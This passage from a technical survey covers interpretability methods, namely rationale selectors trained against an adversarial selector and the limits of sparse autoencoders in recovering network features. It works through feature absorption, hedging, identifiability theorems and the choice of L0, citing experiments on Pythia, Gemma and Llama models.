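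Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and get a positive prediction. Training then teaches the predictor to answer 50/50 on the attacker's selections, so the full stop is no longer a useful signal.

Some reviews contain both real praise and real criticism, so the attacker may also select meaningful words. Suppose the ordinary selector and the attacker pass on the same positive phrase equally often. The predictor's target is then 1 in half the cases and 0.5 in the other half, so its output settles at 0.75. Liu and colleagues prove that its confidence is at least 0.75 if positive phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

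The attacker usually succeeded against the standard system. After the extra training, its success rate fell to around 50%, as expected if the predictor had learned to ignore the attacker's words. F1 improved in all nine beer settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points, and in all three hotel settings, with the largest gain from 33.5 to 47.1 for reviews of hotel service. Each text result comes from a single training run, and the standard method's scores varied considerably between runs in the group's 2024 experiments, so any one gain is weak evidence of improvement. But gains in all twelve settings are unlikely to be due to luck.

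### What agreement with human-marked words shows

Most of these results measure how well the selected text agrees with the words or sentences that people marked as relevant. Liu and colleagues (2023, 2024) treat this agreement as a measure of whether a rationale is causal. It can be good evidence about which text determines the label, especially if people assigned the labels by reading those words, but it is much weaker evidence about what a network depends on.

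A selector can agree closely with human annotations and still encode the label in which words it selects. Lei and colleagues counted a selected word as correct if it came from a sentence about the right aspect. A selector that passed on a comma from the smell sentence for good beers and a full stop from the same sentence for bad ones would get a perfect score. Even if annotators marked individual words, a selector could use the whole review to predict the label and then signal it by choosing different marked words. Low agreement also doesn't show that a rationale misrepresents the predictor, because the predictor may in fact use a comment on palate to predict the smell rating. Low agreement combined with high accuracy is still a useful warning of a problem in the data or the mask.

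EVAL-X comes closer to testing the system itself, since it detects information in the mask that the selected parts don't contain. But its evaluator is trained on the labels, so a good score shows that the selected parts predict the label, possibly as proxies. To find what the complete system depends on, the experimenter has to change a word and rerun the selector, because holding the mask fixed would hide any effect of an unselected word.

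An explanation of an existing network must use that network as the predictor. Senetaire and colleagues distinguish this from training a new predictor to imitate the network, which they say is how L2X and INVASE work. The selected words then explain the imitation, not the original network. Keeping the original network fixed prevents it from learning to infer the answer from the selector's choice of words. However, the selector can still choose words that happen to produce the right output when the rest are missing, whether or not the network relied on them in the full text.

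Training can also use human rationales. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, first train an ordinary rationale system, then compare its selections with human rationales for a small part of the data. They define a potential shortcut as any word the system selected but people did not mark. One version of their method trains the predictor to give every class equal probability when it sees only these shortcuts. In their example, a system classifies a film review as negative because the film "received a lukewarm response on review sites". People had not marked the phrase because they thought other critics' opinions shouldn't decide whether a film is bad. The extra training is meant to produce a system that relies less on such phrases.

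## When sparse autoencoders recover the directions a network uses

A selector that picks words from a review at least starts with a list of words. Nobody has such a list for the inside of a network, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn the candidates as well as choose among them. For an activation a, which is a list of d numbers, the encoder computes how active each of p latents is:

f = σ(W(a − b) + c)

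The decoder's reconstruction is the weighted sum of directions introduced earlier, â = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₚvₚ.

In the standard version σ is ReLU, and training chooses W, b, c and the directions v to minimise the average of

½‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The f's are never negative, so the second term is an L1 penalty. Each v must have length 1, so that training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the f's and lengthening the v's. A TopK SAE uses a σ that keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty.

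### Overlapping directions and features that fire together

If the directions were already known, finding f for one activation would be a lasso problem with nonnegative coefficients. The activation would be the outcome vector, with each of its d coordinates as one observation, and the dictionary would be the design matrix. The theorems on support recovery therefore apply directly, with cosines between directions in place of correlations between variables. The three-variable example applies too. If the network writes v₁ + v₂, the lasso also selects a third direction that overlaps enough with both.

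When the SAE also has to learn the directions, the result depends on which features fire together, which is separate from how much their directions overlap. Features for French and for legal text might have orthogonal directions and still be active together throughout a collection of French court rulings, while features for Monday and Tuesday might have similar directions but rarely be active on the same word. With a known dictionary, only the overlap matters because each activation is a separate regression, but when the dictionary is learned, co-firing can give the wrong directions a lower sparsity penalty. For example, if v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal and always active together at strength 1, a single latent halfway between them reconstructs the activation perfectly at a strength of 1.41, while two separate latents have a total activity of 2.

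### How many active features a known dictionary allows

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different exact codes with k or fewer active latents each, because subtracting one code from the other would give a dependent set of at most 2k directions.

Any three of the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) are linearly dependent, so their spark is 3, which is too low to guarantee unique codes with two active latents. For example, the activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, but it is also the third plus the fourth. Using the third and fourth directions takes a total activity of 2, compared with 2.8 for the first and second, so an L1 penalty selects the third and fourth even if the network used the first and second.

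In high dimensions the outlook is better. Suppose the dictionary has 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions.

| Result | Active features it covers | What it promises without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual coherence, about 0.19 here | 3 | The lasso finds every active set of this size |
| Wainwright's threshold for random designs | About 43 | The lasso finds nearly every active set of this size |
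| Spark, 769 here | 384 | The code is unique, but finding it may take a search through subsets |

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs of exactly this shape with 40 active latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Forty is close to the limit for random directions, and learned directions overlap more than random ones. Their overlap measure implies a typical cosine of 0.048 among the 80 latents that respond most strongly to an input, compared with 0.036 for random directions. A few pairs may be much closer than this average.

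A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can still satisfy the irrepresentable condition. When only one feature is active, the condition holds unless another direction is an exact copy of that feature's direction. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) is therefore too strong in stating that such dictionaries necessarily violate it. Other kinds of structure can also make codes unique. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) proves uniqueness for dictionaries in which each direction uses only a few coordinates and small groups of directions together cover many different coordinates. Mendoza-Smith offers these worst-case conditions as a reason for the design and doesn't claim that his trained SAEs meet them.

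### Learning the dictionary as well

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) studies dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions. Each feature's activity across all the inputs forms a row of numbers. Describing the same data with other directions replaces these rows with weighted sums of them. If features fire independently, each on 1% of inputs, a weighted sum of two rows is nonzero on about 2%, so the true rows are the sparsest.

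They prove that about n log n samples are enough to make the answer unique in n dimensions, up to the order and scale of the features. They also give an efficient algorithm, which looks for the mixtures with the smallest L1 norm. It needs about n² log² n samples and tolerates up to roughly √n active features per sample, or about 28 in 768 dimensions if we ignore constants. Co-firing matters more than geometric overlap, since the directions can be arbitrarily close together as long as they are linearly independent. If two features always fire together, a mixture of their rows is nonzero on the same 1% of inputs as each row, so sparsity can't distinguish the true rows from the mixture.

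Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, analyse something closer to an SAE's objective, the smallest total L1 activity that reconstructs the data exactly. They too assume a square dictionary and independent firing, with each feature active with probability p₁ and at a strength drawn from a Gaussian distribution. With many samples, the true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability if

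μ₂ < 1 − p₁

where μ₂ is the largest value, over all directions, of the root of the summed squared cosines with the other directions. In 768 dimensions with p₁ = 0.05, cosines of equal size would have to stay below 0.034. The number of samples needed grows only as K log K for K directions. But a local minimum guarantees recovery only if training starts close enough to it. In two dimensions Gribonval and Schnass found no other minima, apart from reorderings and sign changes, and they leave larger problems open.

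SAEs usually have several times more directions than dimensions, and features in text don't fire independently, so neither theorem covers them. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) allow extra directions and show that the spark condition makes the dictionary unique if the data also contain enough different sparse combinations. Their construction uses k·C(p, k)² samples, where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from p. That is 4,050 samples for two active features out of ten, but more than 10¹⁹⁴ for 40 out of 4,096. They add that a large enough number of random samples typically works, so the construction uses far more samples than are needed in practice.

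### What a one-step encoder misses

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE's encoder may compute the wrong code. Consider three features in a plane, with directions at 0°, 45° and 90°, and only one active at a time. The latent for the middle feature switches on when w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ exceeds a threshold t, where a₁ and a₂ are the activation's coordinates. For the latent to stay off when either neighbour is at its maximum strength s, both w₁s and w₂s must be at most t. When the middle feature is active at strength r, the weighted sum is then at most 1.41·t·r/s, so the latent stays off whenever r is below 71% of s.

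A lasso solver avoids this problem by repeatedly subtracting its current reconstruction from the activation, checking which directions correlate with the remainder, and adjusting the code. When only the feature at 0° is active, shrinkage leaves an error of length λ in that direction. The middle direction's correlation with this error is 0.71λ, which is too small to activate it, however strong the 0° feature is.

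Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured this loss on artificial 768-dimensional activations, each with about 60 active features whose directions were random. They froze each trained dictionary and recomputed the codes with an iterative lasso solver. The first column of results in the table gives the average cosine between learned and true directions, and the other two give correlations between learned and true activity. In all three, 1 is a perfect match.

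| SAE and number of latents | Directions | Codes from the encoder | Codes from the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU, 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK, 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK, 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK, 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the dictionary is right, the encoder causes most of the remaining error. When it is wrong, a better solver hardly helps.

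Choi and colleagues therefore use the solver throughout training. They also refit the selected coefficients without the sparsity penalty, to undo shrinkage, and add a penalty on latents that have very similar directions and are active on the same input. Their method recovered the directions and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, with dictionaries 4 to 16 times wider than the activation and some features much rarer than others. But the directions were random and the features fired independently, so the experiment did not test strong overlap or correlated firing. If a network uses two similar directions together, the penalty on similar latents would push the latents away from those directions.

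### Theorems about SAEs

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study a simplified SAE that has no biases or L1 penalty and uses the decoder's directions as its encoder weights. They show that when the true directions form a regular arrangement, such as opposite pairs or polygons, those directions minimise the reconstruction loss, but the latents can still have the wrong values. To compute each latent, the SAE takes its feature's true activity, adds every other feature's activity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions, and applies ReLU to the sum. The latents are therefore correct when only one feature is active and the cosines are zero or negative. Cui and colleagues prove full recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two features almost never fire at once.

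Two of their examples show what happens otherwise.

| True directions | True activity | SAE's latents |
|---|---|---|
| One separate, two opposite | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| Three in a plane, 120° apart | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

They call these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing, but the two have different causes. In the first example, the two opposite features cancel except for a difference of 0.2, so no method could recover the rest from the network's activation. In the second, the activation still contains the feature that the encoder loses, and a solver could find the exact code of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

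Cui and colleagues conclude that full recovery is impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. Their theorems support this for the simplified SAE. However, Choi and colleagues' ReLU SAE, which has separate encoder weights, recovered nearly all of its 3,072 directions with 60 features active.

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues multiply the reconstruction error on each coordinate of the activation by a weight, which should be smaller where more features mix. In artificial data, they set the weight using the coordinate's variance, which brought the latents closer to the true activities when many features were active. On Pythia-160M, reweighting raised an interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. The score measures how well one language model can predict where else a latent will be active from another model's summary of the texts that activate it most. A high score shows that a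 latent is easy to describe, but not that it matches a feature.

Nelson and colleagues ask when two separately trained SAEs must agree. They prove that the directions and codes match approximately, up to order and sign, under four conditions:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation with little error.
- The directions active on any two inputs, taken together, are nearly orthogonal.
- No two latents always fire together, and some pairs of inputs have exactly one active latent in common.
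- The strengths of the active latents vary independently enough that they don't stay in fixed proportions.

The second condition limits geometric overlap and the third limits co-firing. The theorem compares two SAEs, but the true dictionary can take the place of the second if the activations are sums of k features that satisfy the same conditions. The first SAE must then be close to the true dictionary. However, the theorem requires near-zero reconstruction error, and on Pythia-160M the error was 15% to 18% of the activation's squared length.

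They also prove that some dictionaries, such as the four directions in the plane, allow several equally accurate encoders that activate different latents. Two runs could therefore learn identical directions but activate different ones for the same input.

The modified TopK SAE lets latents be negative, penalizes overlap among the latents that respond most strongly to an input, and, in one version, replaces the one-step encoder with five steps modelled on a lasso solver.

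### Known directions that SAEs fail to find

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has recovered the directions a network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Three popular kinds of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. This setting is hard. By Wainwright's threshold, the lasso would need about 344 dimensions to select the right 20 features reliably, even with the true dictionary. A TopK SAE nevertheless recovered the directions almost perfectly in one of the two variants tested. An SAE learns each direction from many activations, so it presumably doesn't need to get every code right.

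Chaudhry and colleagues varied overlap while keeping the number of active features at 16. They mixed each of 1,024 directions with a shared one, so that the expected cosine between any two was either 0 or 0.9. At 0, every type of SAE worked reasonably well. At 0.9, more than 95% of a TopK SAE's latents were dead, meaning they never activated. If all the cosines were exactly 0.9, the irrepresentable quantity q would be 0.993, so a lasso with the true dictionary could still succeed on noiseless data. But q is so close to 1 that a little noise would spoil the result, and an SAE also has to learn the directions.

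Their own SAE reduced the share of dead latents to about 41%. It adds a ridge penalty and, like the adaptive lasso, gives each latent its own L1 weight, which is larger for latents with lower average activity over the data. This weighting may suppress spurious latents, but it also penalises real features that are rare.

Strong overlap also makes recovery hard to measure. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), which varies both overlap and the number of active features, warns that one learned direction can resemble several true ones. In Chaudhry and colleagues' construction, a latent that learned only the shared direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with every feature without identifying any of them.

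When features fire together, a sparse autoencoder can fail to recover them even if its reconstruction is nearly perfect. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports that none of 200 training runs recovered the full dictionary when some features fired only alongside others. The learned directions typically had cosines of 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature, and about ten times too many latents were active. In the simplest case, the best solution to the objective is known to merge such features. No run merged them, so training seems to have stopped at a different solution.

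### Agreement between training runs

Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so researchers compare SAEs trained from different random starting points. Two SAEs that had both found the true directions would match, so a mismatch shows that at least one is wrong. The size of the mismatch also gives a minimum for the error. For example, two matched directions with a cosine of 0.81 are 36° apart, so at least one of them is 18° or more from any given true direction.

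The table shows how closely Nelson and colleagues' runs agree. For directions, it gives the average cosine similarity after matching latents between runs. For active latents, it gives the share of latents active in either run that were active in both.

| Model | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active latents | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
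| TopK | 0.61 | 11% | 0.81 | 40% |
| Negative values allowed | 0.94 | 49% | 0.87 | 63% |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.93 | 49% | 0.86 | 53% |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.80 | 38% |

The artificial features could be negative, so an ordinary TopK SAE would have needed two latents for each feature but had only one. This explains at least part of the jump between the first two rows. On Pythia, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of training the encoder. Another possibility is that real activations have many sparse codes of nearly equal quality, and a more flexible encoder can reach more of them.

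Some disagreement between SAEs is only about the order of the latents, which an ordinary SAE leaves arbitrary. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train an SAE to reconstruct activations from its first latent, then its first two, and so on, so that the most useful latents come first. They state that this recovers the true dictionary in order whenever its spark is large enough. However, the result also requires varied data, which the proof doesn't account for. If two features always fire together at equal strength, one latent can represent both with no loss in reconstruction, even when the spark is large.

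On Google's Gemma-2-2B, the order of the latents correlated at almost 0.8 between runs. The directions of the early latents also agreed better than in the comparison SAEs, which order latents only in groups. Later latents agreed less, and so did the dictionary as a whole.

SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random initialisation. When Wang and colleagues trained two SAEs on different text but from the same initialisation, the order of the latents matched almost perfectly and their average cosine similarity was 0.8. They suspect that training had hardly moved the later latents, in which case much of the match came from the shared initial values.

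Choi and colleagues offer the best case for treating agreement between runs as evidence of recovery. Across their artificial settings, agreement correlated with recovery of the truth at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes. Their method also increased agreement on real vision and language models, by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for codes over the average of six other SAEs. But when directions are random and features fire independently, no particular wrong answer is favored, so failed runs tend to differ. Features that always fire together push every run toward the same wrong latent. Runs can share errors in simpler data too. In Wang and colleagues' artificial test, ordinary SAEs had an average cosine of 0.57 with one another and only 0.48 with the truth.

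Even the correct sparse description of a layer's activations might not show what the network uses, because the SAE objective leaves out the rest of the network. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, argue that SAE results vary between runs for the same reason, so better tuning won't remove the variation. They instead fit a linear approximation to how activations change from layer to layer, and prove that enough data determines its eigenvalues. But the directions corresponding to those eigenvalues predicted the effects of ablation on a name-completion task less well than principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance.

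Nelson and colleagues' results on Pythia also show that an SAE can agree better between runs yet be less useful for intervention. The SAE that allows negative values agreed best between runs, but it scored lowest on a test of whether zeroing a latent affects one concept and leaves others alone (0.031, against 0.043 for TopK). It was also worse than TopK at removing a spurious correlation, though Nelson and colleagues note that setting latents to zero may favour TopK. Both tests measure the effect on classifiers trained to read the activations, so neither shows which latents Pythia's later layers depend on.

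## How sparse autoencoders merge features that fire together

If two orthogonal features always fire together, an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by representing both with one latent. Merging also happens when the features fire together only some of the time, and the penalty is not the only cause.

### How a child feature absorbs its parent

Many concepts form hierarchies. If a network has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", the first is the parent and the second is the child. The parent is active on every word that starts with S, including "short", so the child is never active without it.

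Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, built a toy model of this with four features, represented by orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions. One feature, the parent, is active on 25% of inputs. Another, the child, is active on 5%, always together with the parent. The other two fire independently. Every active feature has strength 1, and the SAE has four latents, enough for one per feature.

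Let u₁ be the parent's direction and u₂ the child's. At least two dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly.

| | Honest dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | Direction u₁, active whenever the parent is | Direction u₁, active only when the child is absent |
| Child latent | Direction u₂ | Direction u₁ + u₂ |
| Average number of active latents | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
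| Average L1 penalty, directions of length 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 |

The trained SAE learned the absorbed dictionary. When all four features fired independently, an SAE of the same kind recovered every direction.

The true features u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal, but the two directions in the absorbed dictionary have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Low coherence among the true features therefore doesn't prevent absorption. Spielman and colleagues' recovery theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the true features give the sparsest description of the data. Here the absorbed dictionary is sparser, because "parent without child" is active on only 20% of inputs, while the parent is active on 25%.

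Chanin and colleagues also prove that each step towards absorption lowers the penalty. Let δ run from 0 for the honest dictionary to 1 for the absorbed one. If p is the probability that both features are active and r the probability that the parent is active alone, the average L1 penalty is

p(2 − δ) + r

which falls from 0.30 to 0.25 in the toy model. The proof lets the absorbing direction grow to length 1.41, which is why it gives 0.25 instead of 0.27. With all directions held at length 1, the penalty still falls at every step.

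Absorption is often partial. If the parent's strength varies, one latent can't reproduce both features in the right proportion, so the parent latent fires weakly as a correction. In one experiment, the parent latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was active alone, 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and zero when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the child sometimes appears without the parent. When this was true of 5% of the child's appearances, the parent latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present.

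An SAE with spare latents can merge features even when they don't form a hierarchy. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives an example in which every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, chosen independently. An SAE with six latents needs two active on each input. With nine, it can have one latent for each combination, such as "red triangle", so that only one is active and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The nine latents reconstruct the activations perfectly, but none of them matches a feature that the network uses.

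### A letter detector that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real network by giving Gemma-2-2B a spelling task. The prompt lists a few words with their first letters, then another word whose first letter the model has to give. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that identifies the letter from the network's activation, and found the latent that best matched the probe.

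One SAE at layer 3 has about 16,000 latents, with 59 active on average. One latent appears to detect words that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but a latent for variants of that word does. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

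Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's margin for "S" over the other letters by more than 6 points, while every other latent had an effect below 0.5. When the experimenters first removed the probe's direction from the latent, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction to spell "short", even though the SAE's main latent for S was at zero. Someone who ablated only the main latent would see no change on this word and might conclude that the model doesn't use the feature to spell it.

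They counted such cases across hundreds of SAEs. A word counts as absorbed if the probe identifies its letter, all the main latents for that letter are inactive, and one other latent aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect on the answer. The count is conservative because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter together. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The test works only up to layer 17, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another position in the text.

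Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.49 for an SAE with 65,536 latents, of which 40 are active on average. They used *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs. Its version of the absorption test also detects partial absorption, so the rate doesn't mean that the main latents were inactive on half the words.

### Hedging: blending features when latents run short

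Absorption needs a latent for each feature. When the dictionary has too few latents, features merge in a different way, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two orthogonal features, u₁ and u₂. Ideally the latent would represent only u₁, but then the SAE fails to reconstruct u₂ whenever it appears. If u₂ tends to appear with u₁, adding a little of u₂ to the latent reduces the average error.

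A short calculation gives the amount. Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 whenever feature 1 is active. The reconstruction can also include a constant, the decoder bias. The squared error is smallest when the bias contains u₂ in proportion to P(2 | not 1), the probability that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is not, and the latent's direction is

u₁ + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] u₂

The table applies this to the four cases that Chanin and colleagues studied.

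| Relation between the features | P(2 given 1) | P(2 given not 1) | Amount of u₂ in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Feature 2 is a child of feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The trained SAEs followed this pattern. With independent features, the latent learned u₁ alone and the bias learned u₂ at a strength of 0.2. With a child feature, the latent contained about a quarter as much of u₂ as of u₁. This is slightly more than the value in the table, as expected, because the encoder also responds to u₂, which makes the latent fire more strongly when the child is present.

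A stronger L1 penalty usually fails to remove the blending because the reconstruction error causes it. If feature 2 is a child, adding u₂ to the encoder never makes the latent fire on additional inputs. If the correlation is negative, the encoder contains a negative amount of u₂, which reduces firing. A stronger penalty helps only when the correlation is weakly positive, because the blended latent then also fires when feature 2 appears alone. In that case, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the blending.

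The sparsity penalty has little influence on a latent's direction when one feature is a child of the other. Suppose the parent is active alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%, and the latent uses one direction of length 1 for both encoding and decoding. A latent pointing along the parent's direction, u₁, has an average squared error of 0.10. The best direction is tilted 17° towards the child's direction, u₂, and has an error of 0.07. If the objective is squared error plus λ times activity, u₁ is better than a slight tilt only once λ reaches 2, but from about λ = 1.05, leaving the latent off altogether gives a lower objective than using it.

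To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had blended in features that now have their own latents, the old directions should shift along the new ones. They subtracted the shift along random directions as a baseline. On Gemma-2-2B, the shift was far larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it did not reach zero even with 65,536 latents. In one example, a new latent for web page style sheets took part of its direction from an old latent for the HTML attribute used to link them.

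The trend with width is good evidence of hedging. The small effect that remains in wide SAEs is less conclusive, because the old latents may drift mostly along directions in which activations vary a lot. New latents, unlike random ones, tend to lie along those directions, so the baseline could be too low.

### When one direction replaces a whole family

A strict enough penalty can also remove the specific features and keep only what they share. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this pays. Each child in their model has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is common to the family, rᵢ is specific to the child, and all these directions are orthogonal. With k children active, encoding each one separately costs kλ under an L0 penalty. Using v alone costs λ plus an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

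λ > α²k / (k − 1)

If α² is 0.1 and two children are active, the shared direction wins once λ exceeds 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues call this absorption, but it differs from what happened to "short". In that case, the specific latent took over the general one without reducing accuracy. Here, the general latent replaces the specific ones and the reconstruction gets worse. Zhang and colleagues also argue that hedging can't explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions in their SAEs have a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But according to Chanin and colleagues, hedging affects the encoder and decoder in the same way, so this similarity doesn't rule it out.

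In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, the dictionaries' structure followed the predicted ordering across families of related words. On the families Zhang and colleagues held out for testing, the partial correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. But adding a child's direction to the network's activations promoted the parent category as much as adding the parent's direction did. The network responds to something in the family's subspace, but the experiment doesn't identify which directions in that subspace it uses.

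### Training with too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents in its dictionary but be allowed to use too few of them at a time. Researchers usually treat the average number of active latents, called L0, as a free choice between a sparser code and a more accurate one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value, which is the number of features active in the network.

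Most of the experiments use BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents varies between inputs but its average is fixed. The main toy model has 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions with randomly generated correlations, and 11 features are active on average.

| SAE's L0 | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent is a mixture, and those for common features are the worst |
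| 11 | The true features |
| 18 | Many correct latents, and some mixtures |

With only five active latents (an L0 of 5), the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions had an error of 4.88. As in the three-variable regression example, too low a limit favours proxies that each cover part of several true variables. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting error against L0, and at low L0 this comparison would rank the correct dictionary below a wrong one.

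Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Take an SAE with the true directions and tilt latent i slightly, from uᵢ towards uᵢ + εuⱼ, keeping its length at 1. Consider the inputs where features i and j are both active, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but the limit excludes latent j. The squared error in the plane of the two directions changes from mⱼ² to

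(mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²)

which is about mⱼ² − 2εmᵢmⱼ for small ε. On every other input, the error grows only in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error, as long as such inputs occur. This explains why starting from the right answer doesn't help. In a five-feature model with two features active on average, they initialised an SAE at the true directions and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from them.

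The proof assumes an SAE that has no biases and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. Under those assumptions, the tilt is always towards uⱼ because both strengths are positive, and it occurs even without correlation, as long as the features are active together. In the five-feature experiments, however, latents mixed in a positive amount of positively correlated features, a negative amount of negatively correlated ones, and nothing when there was no correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the theorem also covers negative mixing, but this doesn't follow from the proof. The decoder bias is a likely reason for the difference. As in the hedging calculation, it can account for a missing feature's average activity, so the latents fit only the deviations from that average.

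Negative mixing could affect many latents, since most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering a model by increasing such a latent's activity would then push the model's activations in a direction that never occurs in ordinary text. They suspect this contributes to the disappointing results of steering with SAEs.

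Changing L0 during training helps only when L0 is lowered. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and ended at 11 still found the correct features, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11.

### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real network, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If two latents both contain some of the same third feature, in amounts γᵢ and γⱼ, their directions have a cosine similarity of γᵢγⱼ even if they are otherwise orthogonal. The diagnostic is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

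c = average of |cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

In the 50-feature model, c was lowest at an L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the features shared only 40 dimensions and so overlapped slightly.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For both models, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can predict a human label, worked best at an L0 near 200 across more than 100 tasks. Most of the published SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100.

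The paper acknowledges that the diagnostic has limits. At layer 5 of Gemma, the curve is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, so the diagnostic is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. It also agrees less well with probing at high L0. Using it requires training many SAEs, and the paper reports tests on only a few layers. A single L0 may not suit every latent, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to improve while others got worse.

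The diagnostic is also reliable only if the network's own features are close to orthogonal. If a network represents Monday and Tuesday with similar directions, a correct dictionary has similar latents for them. Because c is an average over about 537 million pairs, it can detect widespread mixing but not a single mixed latent like the one for "short".

Other results on Gemma-2-2B point to different L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise between their tests, though scores on some were best above 400. In the first-letter experiments, the cleanest letter detectors appeared at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second. These are all tests of human concepts, which may not match the features the network uses. The toy models are strong evidence that a low L0 does damage, but the evidence that 200 is the right value for these networks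 is much weaker.

### False differences between two models

An L1 penalty can also make two networks look more different than they are. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, such as a base language model and the chat model that a company trained from it. Each latent has a single activity but a separate direction for each model, and the penalty is

λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖vⱼ base‖ + ‖vⱼ chat‖)

If a latent's base direction has a length near zero, researchers read the latent as a concept that chat training introduced. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty produces false "chat-only" latents.

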